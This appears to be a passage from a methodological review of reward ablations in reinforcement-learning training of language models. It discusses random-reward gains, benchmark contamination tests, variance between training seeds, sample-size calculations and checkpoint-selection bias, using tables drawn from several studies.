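They then ran an experiment without a language model. In a two-armed bandit, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions, which here had the same average payoff. Training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, produced no preference for either action, while training with GRPO shifted the program towards whichever action was more likely at the start. A bandit problem has no test questions to memorise, so this bias doesn't depend on contamination.

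But the bandit can't show that the favoured behaviour is good. Writing code helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but OLMo2-7B-SFT answers 21.0% of questions correctly with code and 40.0% without, so strengthening the same behaviour in that model would do harm. GRPO also differs from RLoo in dividing by the standard deviation, as well as in clipping. Shao and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by switching it off in three ways, and random rewards then gave no reliable gain over 650 steps, although some seeds still improved by chance.

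Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping account. They derive bounds on the clipping bias and conclude that it is too small for the model to learn from directly. In their analysis, clipping concentrates the model's outputs, which doesn't guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which are hard to reconcile with the flat Llama results above. A researcher therefore can't assume from a model's family that random rewards won't improve it, and has to test the model.

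### Benchmarks the model has seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to contamination, meaning the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
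| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence of leakage, and Qwen3 models gave similar results. The test works less well when the prompt includes more of the question. With 80% visible, even Llama correctly completed 17.8% of MATH500 questions, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.

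Both arms of an ablation start from the same model, so contamination doesn't automatically favour one of them. It can create a false gain if one reward is better at bringing out remembered answers. It can also hide a real effect, because questions that both models answer from memory can't show a difference in reasoning.

To test rewards on questions that no model had seen, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 expressions of a given length and held out 300. Exact answers often have many decimals, so a reward of 1 or 0 almost never paid out and training became unstable. They used a graded reward instead, where a is the model's answer and b the correct one:

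reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 210 earns a reward of 0.475 and 200.1 earns about 0.95. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong-answer rewards gave unstable, marginal gains at best, and a reward that favoured incorrect answers made performance collapse.

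They conclude that contamination, not strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH500. Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out mathematical ability. Long decimal arithmetic differs from contest mathematics in ways other than being new to the model, and Qwen's accuracy on it falls as the number of steps grows. Random rewards may have failed there because Qwen was weak at the task.

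*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers that retrieve memorised answers. It treats a question as leaked if the model's answer changes from wrong to right during training, although ordinary learning would produce the same change.

### How well the model already does the task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues propose that uninformative rewards work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the questions. They measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. From n samples with c correct, the estimate for one question is

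pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 2 of 16 samples right has a pass@1 of 12.5% on that question but a pass@8 of 77%. The ability is there, and training only has to make it show up more often.

They trained two models on maths or logic puzzles with several rewards. The table includes SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, and Operation, one part of a test designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The last column is calculated from their scores.

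| Model and test | Start | Correct answers | Random | Format only | Correct minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 6.8 |
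| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Neither model could complete a single truncated question from Operation, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on it by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. The scores are consistent with a test of 250 questions, for which Wang's rule requires a gain of about 6 points, so sampling of questions and answers doesn't easily explain even Llama's gain. The effect therefore doesn't require contamination, though contamination may well add to it on MATH500.

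The proposed rule has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, even though it could solve almost none of the problems before training. Rewarding wrong answers lowered both models' scores on another part of the test that includes Operation, even though that part also counts as a good fit. Format learning also explains some of the gains. On MATH500, the format-only reward worked nearly as well for Qwen as the random reward, but it worked much less well on Operation.

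The last column of the table is more useful for designing an ablation than the dispute over causes, because it shows how strongly a score responds to information about correctness rather than to training in general. Llama's score on Operation responds weakly, while Qwen's score on SynLogic responds strongly. If random and correct rewards give similar scores on a test, that test is unlikely to reveal a subtler difference between two informative rewards.

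### Training on the test questions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model gains from training on the test questions themselves. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

gap = (score after training on test questions − score after training on training questions) / score after training on test questions

The experiments used GRPO with a correct-answer reward and averaged results over ten evaluation runs. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct include scores on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, and HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions.

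| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53% |

On MATH, a tenth of the training questions was enough to reach 73.6%. If training on the exact test questions reaches only 74.0%, ordinary training has little room left to improve on this benchmark, and an auxiliary reward that helps may still show no gain, which would be a false null.

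The 74.0% is the limit of this recipe on this model. The model still gets a quarter of the questions wrong, and a different reward might correct some of those errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret the tiny gaps as a defect of the benchmarks, but a method that generalises well to similar questions would also produce them. On HeadQA the gap is close to zero, yet the untrained and trained models still score 23 points apart, so the gap should be interpreted together with that difference.

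They contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, where the gap on MATH was 35%. That comparison is questionable because the supervised model trained on the test questions scored 64.2%, below the untrained model. On HeadQA, the corresponding scores match the untrained scores to two decimal places for both model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

Their breakdown by difficulty is more useful for an ablation. They trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and tested all five on every level. The models' average scores were nearly identical, even though those trained on easy problems did poorly on hard ones. Reporting each arm's score by difficulty level could reveal a reward effect that doesn't show in the average.

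### Choosing the models and the questions

Researchers should run an ablation on at least two model families and report each family's results separately. If a reward adds six points on Qwen and none on Llama, the average gain of three points describes neither model. A reward that works on one family may still be worth using there, but researchers have to name that family when they claim the reward works.

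The second model family must also be able to learn the task. If the outcome reward barely changes a model's score, a null result for the auxiliary reward is weak evidence that the auxiliary reward has no effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 6.1 points on MATH500 from correct-answer rewards but 20.2 on SynLogic, so SynLogic is better for comparing rewards on that model.

Test questions should be newer than the training data of every model in the comparison. Freshly generated problems and recent contests meet this requirement, although a single contest usually has too few questions. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct-answer rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, where the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. When researchers don't know what a model was trained on, the truncated-question test is an easy check, and they can use a second model to control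 for endings that are guessable.

New questions can still be too hard or too easy. Suppose a reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.22 on every question of a 500-question test. The standard errors here follow Wang's rule for one run per arm:

| Outcome-only score | Score with the reward | Gain | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
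| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

If a model scores 95%, the test would need about six times as many questions to show the same effect equally clearly, and roughly the same is true near 5%. Scores between about 20% and 80% are a reasonable target.

Researchers can use the starting model or a separate pilot run to find questions in that range, but not the final evaluation of either arm. If they keep only the questions that the outcome-only model got wrong, that model scores zero by construction, so an equally good model would get some of them right and appear better.

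Training questions also need a suitable difficulty. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, a group of eight answers contains both right and wrong ones only 15% of the time. An auxiliary reward may look valuable on such questions only because it supplies some signal, and the advantage could disappear on questions of moderate difficulty.

### Arms with uninformative rewards

*Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a control when testing new methods. A random-reward arm shows how much of the gain over the starting model arises even when the reward carries no information, and it complements the format-only control described earlier.

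These arms need as many steps as the others. Random rewards worked more slowly than the other rewards, and on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they produced a gain only after about 100 steps, so a short pilot could miss the effect. The arms also need more than one training seed, because a single random-reward run can drift up or down.

Neither arm shows whether an auxiliary score is informative when it is added to a correct-answer reward. A closer control keeps the correct-answer reward but shuffles the auxiliary scores among the answers to each question. Shuffling preserves the average and spread of the scores for each question but removes their connection to particular answers. If the shuffled arm does as well as the real one, the content of the auxiliary score didn't cause the gain. The gain may instead come from the extra updates on questions where every answer earned the same correct-answer reward.

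## Repeating the training run with different seeds

A trained model is only one of many that the same training recipe could have produced, and evaluating it repeatedly doesn't show how much the others would differ.

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, list enough individual scores to show how much the draw can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a correct-answer reward, and varied only the training problems. One arm trained on the tenth of a problem pool that least activated 46 attention heads, components of the model that seem to matter for reasoning. Another trained on a random tenth. These are the scores on GSM8K:

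| Training seed | Selected problems | Random problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 85.97 | 84.61 | 1.36 |
| 3407 | 83.70 | 83.85 | −0.15 |
| 31415 | 89.99 | 84.00 | 5.99 |
| 2024 | 84.91 | 83.02 | 1.89 |
| 7 | 84.46 | 83.62 | 0.84 |

A study with one run per arm could have drawn any of the 25 possible pairs of runs and reported anything from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 7.0. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so by Wang's rule a gap of 6 points is about six standard errors. Such a gap would correctly describe the difference between those two models but would be a poor guide to the effect of the selection method.

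The paper contains both kinds of analysis. A question-level test on one pair of models gives p = 0.00033. A model fitted to all five seeds, with an effect that can vary by seed, gives a 91.3% probability that the selection method helps. That figure may be too high, since it covers the three benchmarks on which the selected problems did best. The counts in the question-level test imply a score of 87.5% for the model trained on selected problems. This matches none of the five scores above, and the discrepancy is unexplained.

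Suppose a reward ablation compares a baseline with an arm that adds an auxiliary reward, using one seed per arm. Training noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the evaluation is exact. If the auxiliary reward has no effect, the difference between the arms has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the auxiliary arm shows a false gain of 3 points or more in about one experiment in seven. If the auxiliary reward adds 2 points, its arm still scores below the baseline in about a quarter of experiments.

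### Dividing compute between seeds and evaluation runs

With S training seeds and K evaluation runs of each trained model, the variance of an arm's mean score on a fixed benchmark is

variance of the mean = training variance / S + prediction variance / (S × K)

Prediction variance here means the variance of the whole benchmark score across evaluation runs. Adding evaluation runs shrinks only the second term, while adding seeds shrinks both. The formula leaves out data noise, which must be accounted for in any claim about questions outside the benchmark.

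The next table takes the 4.8 points of prediction noise from the earlier AIME example and assumes 2 points of training noise.

| Training seeds | Evaluation runs per seed | Standard error of the arm's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 8 | 2.6 points |
| 1 | 64 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 16 | 1.2 points |
| 8 | 8 | 0.9 points |

The third, fifth and sixth rows all use 64 evaluation runs. Spreading these runs over eight models rather than one cuts the standard error by more than half. With a single seed, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points, however many evaluation runs are added.

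Adding one more seed, evaluated as often as the others, beats any number of further runs on the existing models once

K > S × prediction variance / training variance

In this example, the variance between evaluation runs is 5.8 times the variance between seeds. A researcher with one seed and six evaluation runs therefore gains more from a second seed than from unlimited further evaluation. With three seeds, a fourth seed is the better choice once each seed has at least 18 evaluation runs.

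That comparison ignores cost, and training is far more expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about 17,600 GPU-hours training 58 models and about 550 evaluating them. For a fixed budget, the best number of evaluation runs per seed is

K = (prediction noise / training noise) × √(cost of a training run / cost of an evaluation run)

If a training run costs 1,000 times as much as one pass over AIME, which is plausible at their prices, the example gives K = 2.4 × 32, or about 76. Evaluating each model 76 times adds less than 8% to the cost of training it, so it is worth doing, although it can't replace training with more seeds. On a large benchmark, prediction noise is already small, so a few evaluation passes are enough.

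With greedy decoding, repeating the evaluation gives nearly the same answers each time, so increasing the number of repeats, K, has little effect. Any luck in which borderline questions a model gets right is then included in the difference between seeds.

### How many seeds an effect requires

Let σ be the standard deviation between the scores of models trained with different seeds, including whatever prediction noise remains after averaging. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, each arm needs about

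n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

seeds. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 the 80% chance. The number of seeds grows with the square of the noise, so doubling σ requires four times as many. The table gives the result for a two-point effect, alongside the number that an ordinary two-sample t-test needs.

| σ | Seeds per arm, formula | Seeds per arm, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1 | 3 |
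| 1 point | 4 | 6 |
| 2 points | 16 | 17 |
| 3 points | 36 | 37 |
| 5 points | 98 | 100 |

The formula underestimates how many seeds are needed when the number is small, because it treats σ as known. In practice, researchers estimate σ from the same few runs, and the t-test requires a larger gap to allow for errors in that estimate. With σ at 1 point and four seeds per arm, the chance of detecting a two-point effect is about 65%, not 80%. The formula gives a single seed in the first row, which is too few to estimate σ.

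An estimate of σ from a pilot study can also be badly wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For a 90% chance of detection, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula, they calculate that about 11 seeds per arm are needed to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. If σ were 2.3, the lower end of the interval, the largest effect would need only 3 seeds per arm.

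If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three seeds is less than half the true value about 22% of the time. A researcher who relies on an estimate that low will plan for less than a quarter of the seeds needed. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with ten, from 0.7 to 1.8 times.

σ is even harder to estimate when runs occasionally collapse, because the scores are then not normally distributed. If one run in ten collapses, three seeds will include no collapsed run 73% of the time, and the estimate of σ will be too small. Ten seeds will still include none 35% of the time.

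If the two arms have different variances, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ² in the formula. In the GSM8K table above, the standard deviation is 2.48 points with selected problems and 0.58 with random ones, so detecting a two-point effect would take about 13 seeds per arm. A researcher who measured only the random arm and assumed the same spread in both would plan for two seeds per arm.

Comparing the arms seed by seed can lower these numbers if a given seed tends to help or hurt both. The scores in *CircuitLens* suggest that the reduction is unreliable. Pairing by seed reduced the standard deviation of the difference by 29% on MinervaMath and 7% on GSM8K, but raised it by 15% on AIME 2024. Two runs that share a seed may begin with the same questions in the same order, but they produce different answers once their training diverges.

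### Measured variation between seeds

Published measurements of σ range from under half a point to more than four. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to write programs under rewards that checked different amounts of the test suite. They repeated the training for three of these rewards with three seeds each, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, retrained three kinds of search agent with five seeds each and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks.

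The last column applies the formula to a two-point effect, without the small-sample correction.

| Study | Training and task | Seeds per arm | σ in points | Seeds needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B | RL, programming | 3 | 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B | RL, programming | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 2 to 4 |
| Ma and colleagues, 3B | RL and supervised, search | 5 | 0.6 to 2.8 | 2 to 31 |
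| Chen and colleagues, 7B | RL, maths | 5 | 0.5 to 3.9 | 1 to 60 |
| Chen and colleagues, 1.5B | RL, maths | 3 | 0.2 to 4.5 | 1 to 80 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 35B | Supervised, Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 | 76 |

The ranges cover different arms and benchmarks within each study, and the extreme values are partly due to chance. The Greek figure comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence of how noisy reinforcement learning would be on the same model. Ma and colleagues found their supervised method slightly steadier than the two reinforcement-learning methods, but its seven-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.7 points against 0.8, a difference too small to detect with five seeds.

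Larger models may vary less between seeds. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the 7-billion-parameter models varied about twice as much as the 32-billion-parameter ones. With three seeds, a twofold difference would be weak evidence for any one reward, but it is more convincing because it holds for all three rewards. Size does not explain all the variation, since the largest model in the table has the noisiest result apart from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter maths models. The largest model is also a mixture of experts, which activates only about 4 billion parameters per token, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this design adds to the noise.

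Benchmark size is easier to account for. Two equally able models will get different questions right, and on a small benchmark these differences don't average out. If each model's successes were independent across questions, the standard deviation between seeds would be √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. The table compares this limit with the measured values for the SD-Search arm.

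| Benchmark | Questions | Measured σ | Limit for independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

Luck on individual questions could explain all of the spread in scores between seeds on Bamboogle, but only a small part of it on 2Wiki. Some seeds must therefore have produced models that were better across 2Wiki as a whole, and testing on more questions would not remove that variation.

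Averaging over the seven benchmarks reduces the variation between seeds less than it would if the benchmarks varied independently. The average score for this arm has a measured standard deviation of 0.8 points, rather than about 0.5, probably because a seed that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others.

Prediction noise can also be mistaken for training noise. Chen and colleagues averaged eight evaluation runs per model on 60 AIME problems, where scores were near 16%. Sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points between models, and they measured 1.3 to 2.0 points in arms with five seeds. To estimate the training variance, researchers can divide the prediction variance by K, the number of evaluation runs per model, and subtract the result from the variance between seeds. With only five seeds, this estimate is rough and can be negative.

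Training instability probably explains the largest differences between seeds. The three Greek runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the low-scoring run, accuracy on logic questions was 35.6%, compared with at least 54% in the other two, and 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to an occasional training failure rather than ordinary variation between runs. With only three runs, either explanation is possible.

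If changing only the seed can move the share of missing answers from 3% to 41%, a single run with a format bonus and a single run without it could differ widely in both format and accuracy even if the bonus had no effect. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning produces swings this large, because a correct-answer reward also pushes the model towards answers that the grader can read.

Runs in the same arm can also differ because they see different data. The GSM8K outlier, seed 31415 with selected problems, also scored highest on MinervaMath, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, so its GSM8K score reflected a better model and not just a lucky evaluation. Each run in that study covered only about 58% of the problems in its subset. Chen and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the variation, although the random arm had the same coverage and varied much less between seeds.

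The noise also depends on the outcome measured. In the Greek runs, the typical length of the reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the 32-billion-parameter models trained with a looser and a stricter reward showed no visible difference in overall score (61.7 ± 0.5% and 61.6 ± 0.2%). On hard problems, 17.3 ± 1.3% of programs exceeded the time or memory limit under the looser reward, compared with 8.7 ± 0.9% under the stricter one. That gap is about nine standard errors, so three seeds were enough to detect it. But the share of hard problems with wrong answers or crashes varied by up to 3.3 points between seeds under the stricter reward, so three seeds would not reliably detect a two-point change in that share.

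### What papers report about their seeds

The number of reward papers that train more than one seed per arm is hard to determine, partly because so many use "seed" to mean a repeated evaluation. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, the older field that trains agents for games and simulated robots, faced the same question in the 2010s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommended reporting interval estimates instead of single averages. This advice was easier to follow in that field because its experiments took far less compute per run than training a language model.

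*CircuitLens* is a good recent example because it reports the score of every seed. The selected problems gained 2.15 points on average over three benchmarks, but leaving out seed 31415 lowers this to 1.26. A mean with a standard deviation would have shown that the arm was noisy, but not that one run caused most of the noise. The paper also reports effect sizes without calling them significant, which is appropriate for arms of three to five seeds.

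Ma and colleagues report their seed results in an appendix, while the main table gives single figures to three decimal places. The appendix supports the main comparison, with the SD-Search agents averaging 42.8% and an outcome-reward method 40.4%, a gap of nearly five standard errors. Some of the differences in the main table are too small to be reliable given the variation between seeds. On Natural Questions, for example, the same two methods differ by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.6.

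*Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports means over five seeds, but the two tables that compare its method with GRPO give no standard deviations. The method updates the model on only a tenth of the tokens in each answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the method scores 66.23% in both tables, but the GRPO baseline is 61.51% in one and 57.45% in the other. The method's lead is either 4.7 or 8.8 points, depending on the table.

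If the two baselines come from separate sets of five runs, σ would have to be about 3.3 points or more for chance to plausibly explain the 4.1-point discrepancy. If σ is smaller, something other than the seed must have changed. A standard deviation beside each mean and a note on which runs went into each table would have helped readers decide between these explanations.

Selective reporting can undo the benefit of extra seeds. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a single-author book based on runs with one or a few GPUs, describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. If a team trains three seeds with a σ of 2 points and publishes the best, the published score is 1.7 points too high on average. Restarting a run that looks bad has a similar effect, particularly when the team restarts only the auxiliary arm. Stating how many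 runs each arm had, including abandoned ones, would let readers allow for this.

### When repeated runs cost too much

Many researchers will object, with reason, that they can't afford to repeat large runs. In Zheng and colleagues' study, one reasoning run with a 32-billion-parameter model took 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or 11,264 GPU-hours. Three seeds for each of two arms would take nearly 68,000 GPU-hours.

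An alternative is to repeat the run on a smaller model. A 7-billion-parameter run in the same study took about 608 GPU-hours. With a σ of 1 point, six seeds per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect, and all 12 runs together would take about 7,300 GPU-hours, less than a single run of the larger model. The effect may not carry over to the larger model, however. Zheng and colleagues found that the trade-off between slow programs and wrong ones appeared on problems of medium difficulty at 7 billion parameters, but only on hard problems at 32 billion. Still, measuring the effect well at the smaller size and then running each arm once at the larger size seems more informative than doing only the larger runs.

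Researchers can also test fewer variants with more seeds each. Chen and colleagues trained 43 models at 7 billion parameters across twelve arms. Two arms with 21 seeds each would have taken one fewer run and, given the spreads measured above, lowered the minimum detectable effect on GSM8K from 3.2 points to 1.6. However, they would have lost the controls that tested other explanations. Researchers who instead run ten ablations with one seed each may not be able to interpret any of them.

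A paper that tests several auxiliary rewards can compare them all with one outcome-only arm. That arm should get extra seeds because its error enters every comparison. With four auxiliary rewards, the best division of a fixed number of runs gives it about twice as many seeds as each of the other arms.

Pooling the estimate of σ across arms makes it more precise when each arm has only a few seeds. Three arms with three seeds each give a 95% interval for σ from about 0.6 to 2.2 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for one arm. Pooling assumes that the arms are equally noisy, which they clearly were not on GSM8K in *CircuitLens*.

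Even a single repeat of the baseline can be worthwhile. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks building new training sets to fix what they thought was a data problem before they reran one configuration with different seeds. The results had a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than every data and recipe effect they had been interpreting from single runs. The check overturned five conclusions they had already written down, and they recommend running it before the ablations.

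A team with only one run per arm can still claim that one released model outscores another, since that claim doesn't require repeating the training with other seeds. To attribute the difference to the reward, the team needs an estimate of σ, the standard deviation of scores across seeds, from a similar model and recipe. Two single runs must differ by at least 2.8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation if σ is 1 point, and by at least 8.3 points if σ is 3 points.

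## Choosing the checkpoint and the statistical test

After training, researchers must choose which saved checkpoint represents each run and how to test the difference between arms. The search-agent experiment by Jayadas and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. It had three arms with three training seeds each. The first arm rewarded exact match, the second rewarded token-F1 (partial credit for overlapping words), and the third rewarded token-F1 with the 0.1 format floor. Every checkpoint answered 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks.

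The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over the benchmarks, for each run's best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| F1 with format floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

These averages weight every benchmark equally, regardless of size. Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two models. Bamboogle, the smallest benchmark, contributes roughly 90% of the variance. If every question counted equally, the standard error would be 0.2 points.

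### Testing whether exact match is worse

Exact match came last at all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, each arm would have a one in three chance of coming last at each seed. The probability that an arm named beforehand would come last all three times is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 3.7%. The probability that any one of the three arms would come last all three times is three times as high, or 11.1%. Jayadas and colleagues report both figures, along with 7.4% for a two-sided test on the named arm.

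They argue that the 3.7% applies because they designed the experiment to test exact match. But in their pilot study on a smaller model, the format floor had looked like the likely loser. If the floored arm had come last three times, they could have argued for 3.7% equally well, so 11.1% seems the fairer figure. Earlier work doesn't settle the expected direction either. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found that F1 rewards gave less stable training and worse results than exact match, mainly because the models learned to withhold answers.

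A paired t-test uses the size of the differences as well as their order. The F1 arm beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, an average of 3.3, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3.1. With three seeds, the 95% interval is

mean difference ± 4.30 × standard deviation of the differences / √3

The resulting 95% confidence interval is −4.4 to 11.1 points, which includes zero, and the p-value is 0.20. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because a spread estimated from only three differences is very imprecise.

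The result that most favours F1, the 6.9-point difference at seed 44, also makes the interval so wide. If that difference had been 1.6 points, the average lead would have been less than half as large, but the interval would have run from 0.7 to 2.4 and excluded zero.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports an almost identical average gap, but its results are more consistent across seeds. Its method, which redistributes credit towards rarer correct solutions, beat plain GRPO on AIME by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points in three seeds when each model had 256 attempts per question. The average gain is 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 6.0. With one attempt per question, the same models show differences of −0.1, 1.0 and −0.5 points, so the evidence supports a gain only when models have many attempts at each question.

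The rank test and the t-test give different p-values for the search agents because they use different information and test different hypotheses. In the rank test, a loss by 0.1 points counts as much as a loss by 6.9. Its null hypothesis is that the reward has no effect on the scores, including their spread. A reward that usually does slightly worse but occasionally does much better could come last at most seeds and still have the same average. The rank test also gets much of its power from the third arm. If only F1 and exact match are compared, three wins out of three give a two-sided p-value of 0.25.

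The t-test estimates the average difference, but with so few seeds it depends on the differences being roughly normal. In reinforcement learning, they can be far from normal. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an intermediate checkpoint of the OLMo-2 model on random rewards in 16 runs. The best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Three runs drawn from those 16 would miss the best run 81% of the time. Random rewards are an extreme case, but they show why three normal-looking scores are weak evidence that the underlying distribution is normal.

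The three losses make it fairly likely, but not certain, that exact match is the weaker reward for the search agents over 180 steps. The size of the deficit is very uncertain.

### The effect of the format floor

The floor is this experiment's only auxiliary reward. With the floor, the F1 arm scored 0.9 points higher at seeds 42 and 43 and 1.0 points lower at seed 44. The average difference is 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 3.0. These runs show no effect of the floor on accuracy, but they are also compatible with a gain or loss of two points, which many papers would report as a finding.

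Jayadas and colleagues suggest the floor for consistent results across seeds and plain F1 for the highest attainable score, though they warn that three seeds are weak support for this advice. The consistency claim is based on the full runs, where scores span 1.3 points with the floor and 6.1 with plain F1. But the runs were limited to 180, 230 and 312 steps at the three seeds, and the longest F1 run was still improving when it stopped, so some of the larger span comes from longer training. In the first 180 steps, the spans are 3.0 and 3.5 points, which is not evidence that the floor reduces variation between seeds.

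The floor did seem to increase the share of valid answers. At seed 42, that share was 98.2% with the floor and 89.3% without it, while accuracy differed by only 0.9 points.

### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Jayadas and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten steps, scored each one on the full set of benchmarks and reported the best. This gave 18 checkpoints to choose from by step 180, and 31 in the longest runs. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise, the highest score is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. The average excess is 1.2 standard deviations with five checkpoints and 2.1 with 31.

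Wang's rule gives a rough estimate of this effect in points. A standard error of 0.6 for the difference between two models corresponds to about 0.4 points of noise in each, so the best of 18 equally good checkpoints would score about 0.8 points too high. The actual excess is probably smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints answer most questions the same way and the early checkpoints of an improving run are unlikely to be the best. Still, 0.8 points is almost as large as the differences between the two F1 arms. Jayadas and colleagues consider only the 6.9-point gap at seed 44 clearly larger than the effect of selection.

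Reporting each arm's best checkpoint inflates its score. The inflation cancels on average when two arms have equally many checkpoints and equally noisy scores, but a noisier arm gains more. For two equally good arms with 20 checkpoints each, and noise of 1 point in one and 2 points in the other, the best scores are on average about 1.9 and 3.7 points too high, so the noisier arm appears to lead by about 1.9 points. The rank test is still valid after selection if every arm uses the same selection rule, because under its null hypothesis every arm benefits equally.

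However, some changes in score during training reflect real changes in the model, and in those cases the best-scoring checkpoint is a better model than the others. At seed 43, the plain F1 arm's score collapsed between steps 130 and 190. Choosing the best checkpoint avoids the collapse. If every run had been scored at step 180, this run would have been measured during its collapse, and exact match might not have ranked last at that seed.

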